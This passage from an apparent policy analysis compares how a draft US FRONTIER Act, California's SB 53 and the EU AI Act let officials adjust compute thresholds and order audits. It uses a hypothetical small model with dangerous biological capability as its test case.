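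Lighter checks also need a rule for when their findings expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a finding should lapse when the facts behind it change, for example when a company replaces a safety filter or connects its model to new tools. Things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, would need a thorough review only once or twice a year. A small firm that did not change its model could then go longer between technical checks than a laboratory that releases something new every month. It would still have to watch for new methods of attack, which can make an unchanged model more dangerous.

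### Who can move the threshold

A threshold that suits today's models and supply of auditors will soon be out of date, so it matters who can change it. Suppose that in March 2027 a small American company releases a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations, and testers find that it can give real help with a biological weapon.

If Congress had enacted the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could do very little, because the model would be well below 10^26 operations and so would not be a frontier model. The House text requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. As efficiency improves, these criteria could call for a lower compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it.

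The Secretary of Commerce also could not suspend the model in an emergency, because emergency orders apply only to frontier models and modified versions of them. Even a giant developer's safety framework has to apply only to its frontier models, and the compliance auditor checks that framework. If the developer left a smaller model out of the framework, the audit would not cover it.

To put the small company under audit, the official would have to lower the revenue and spending thresholds as well as the compute threshold. Any change would also take effect at least 180 days after publication, on top of the time needed for public comment. Congress understandably wants the one-way rule to stop an official from gradually extending the law to small firms that legislators meant to exempt. It could address that concern by letting the official lower a threshold temporarily, with the change lapsing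 after a year unless Congress confirmed it.

Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on SB 53's definitions. After a discovery in March 2027, legislators could act without waiting for the next report, but an ordinary bill passed that autumn would take effect in January 2028. If they waited for the report, the change would probably come in January 2029. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. SB 53 requires no audits, so a lower threshold would bring the company only reporting duties unless legislators added more.

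In the EU, the model would already be in the systemic-risk tier, because it is above 10^25 operations. If it were slightly below, the European Commission could designate it individually. The Commission could have the model evaluated and could ultimately order the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also raise or lower the compute threshold for everyone, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms as a reason for changing it. The EU has no compulsory yearly audit, but its officials could get an outside examination of this model long before American officials could.

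Designating a single model for audit also takes far fewer auditors than lowering a threshold. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, lowering the American threshold to the European one would roughly double the number of models covered. Most of the added models would probably be harmless. Designating only the dangerous model would add one audit, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors could include the power to do so in their next draft without changing the bill's thresholds.
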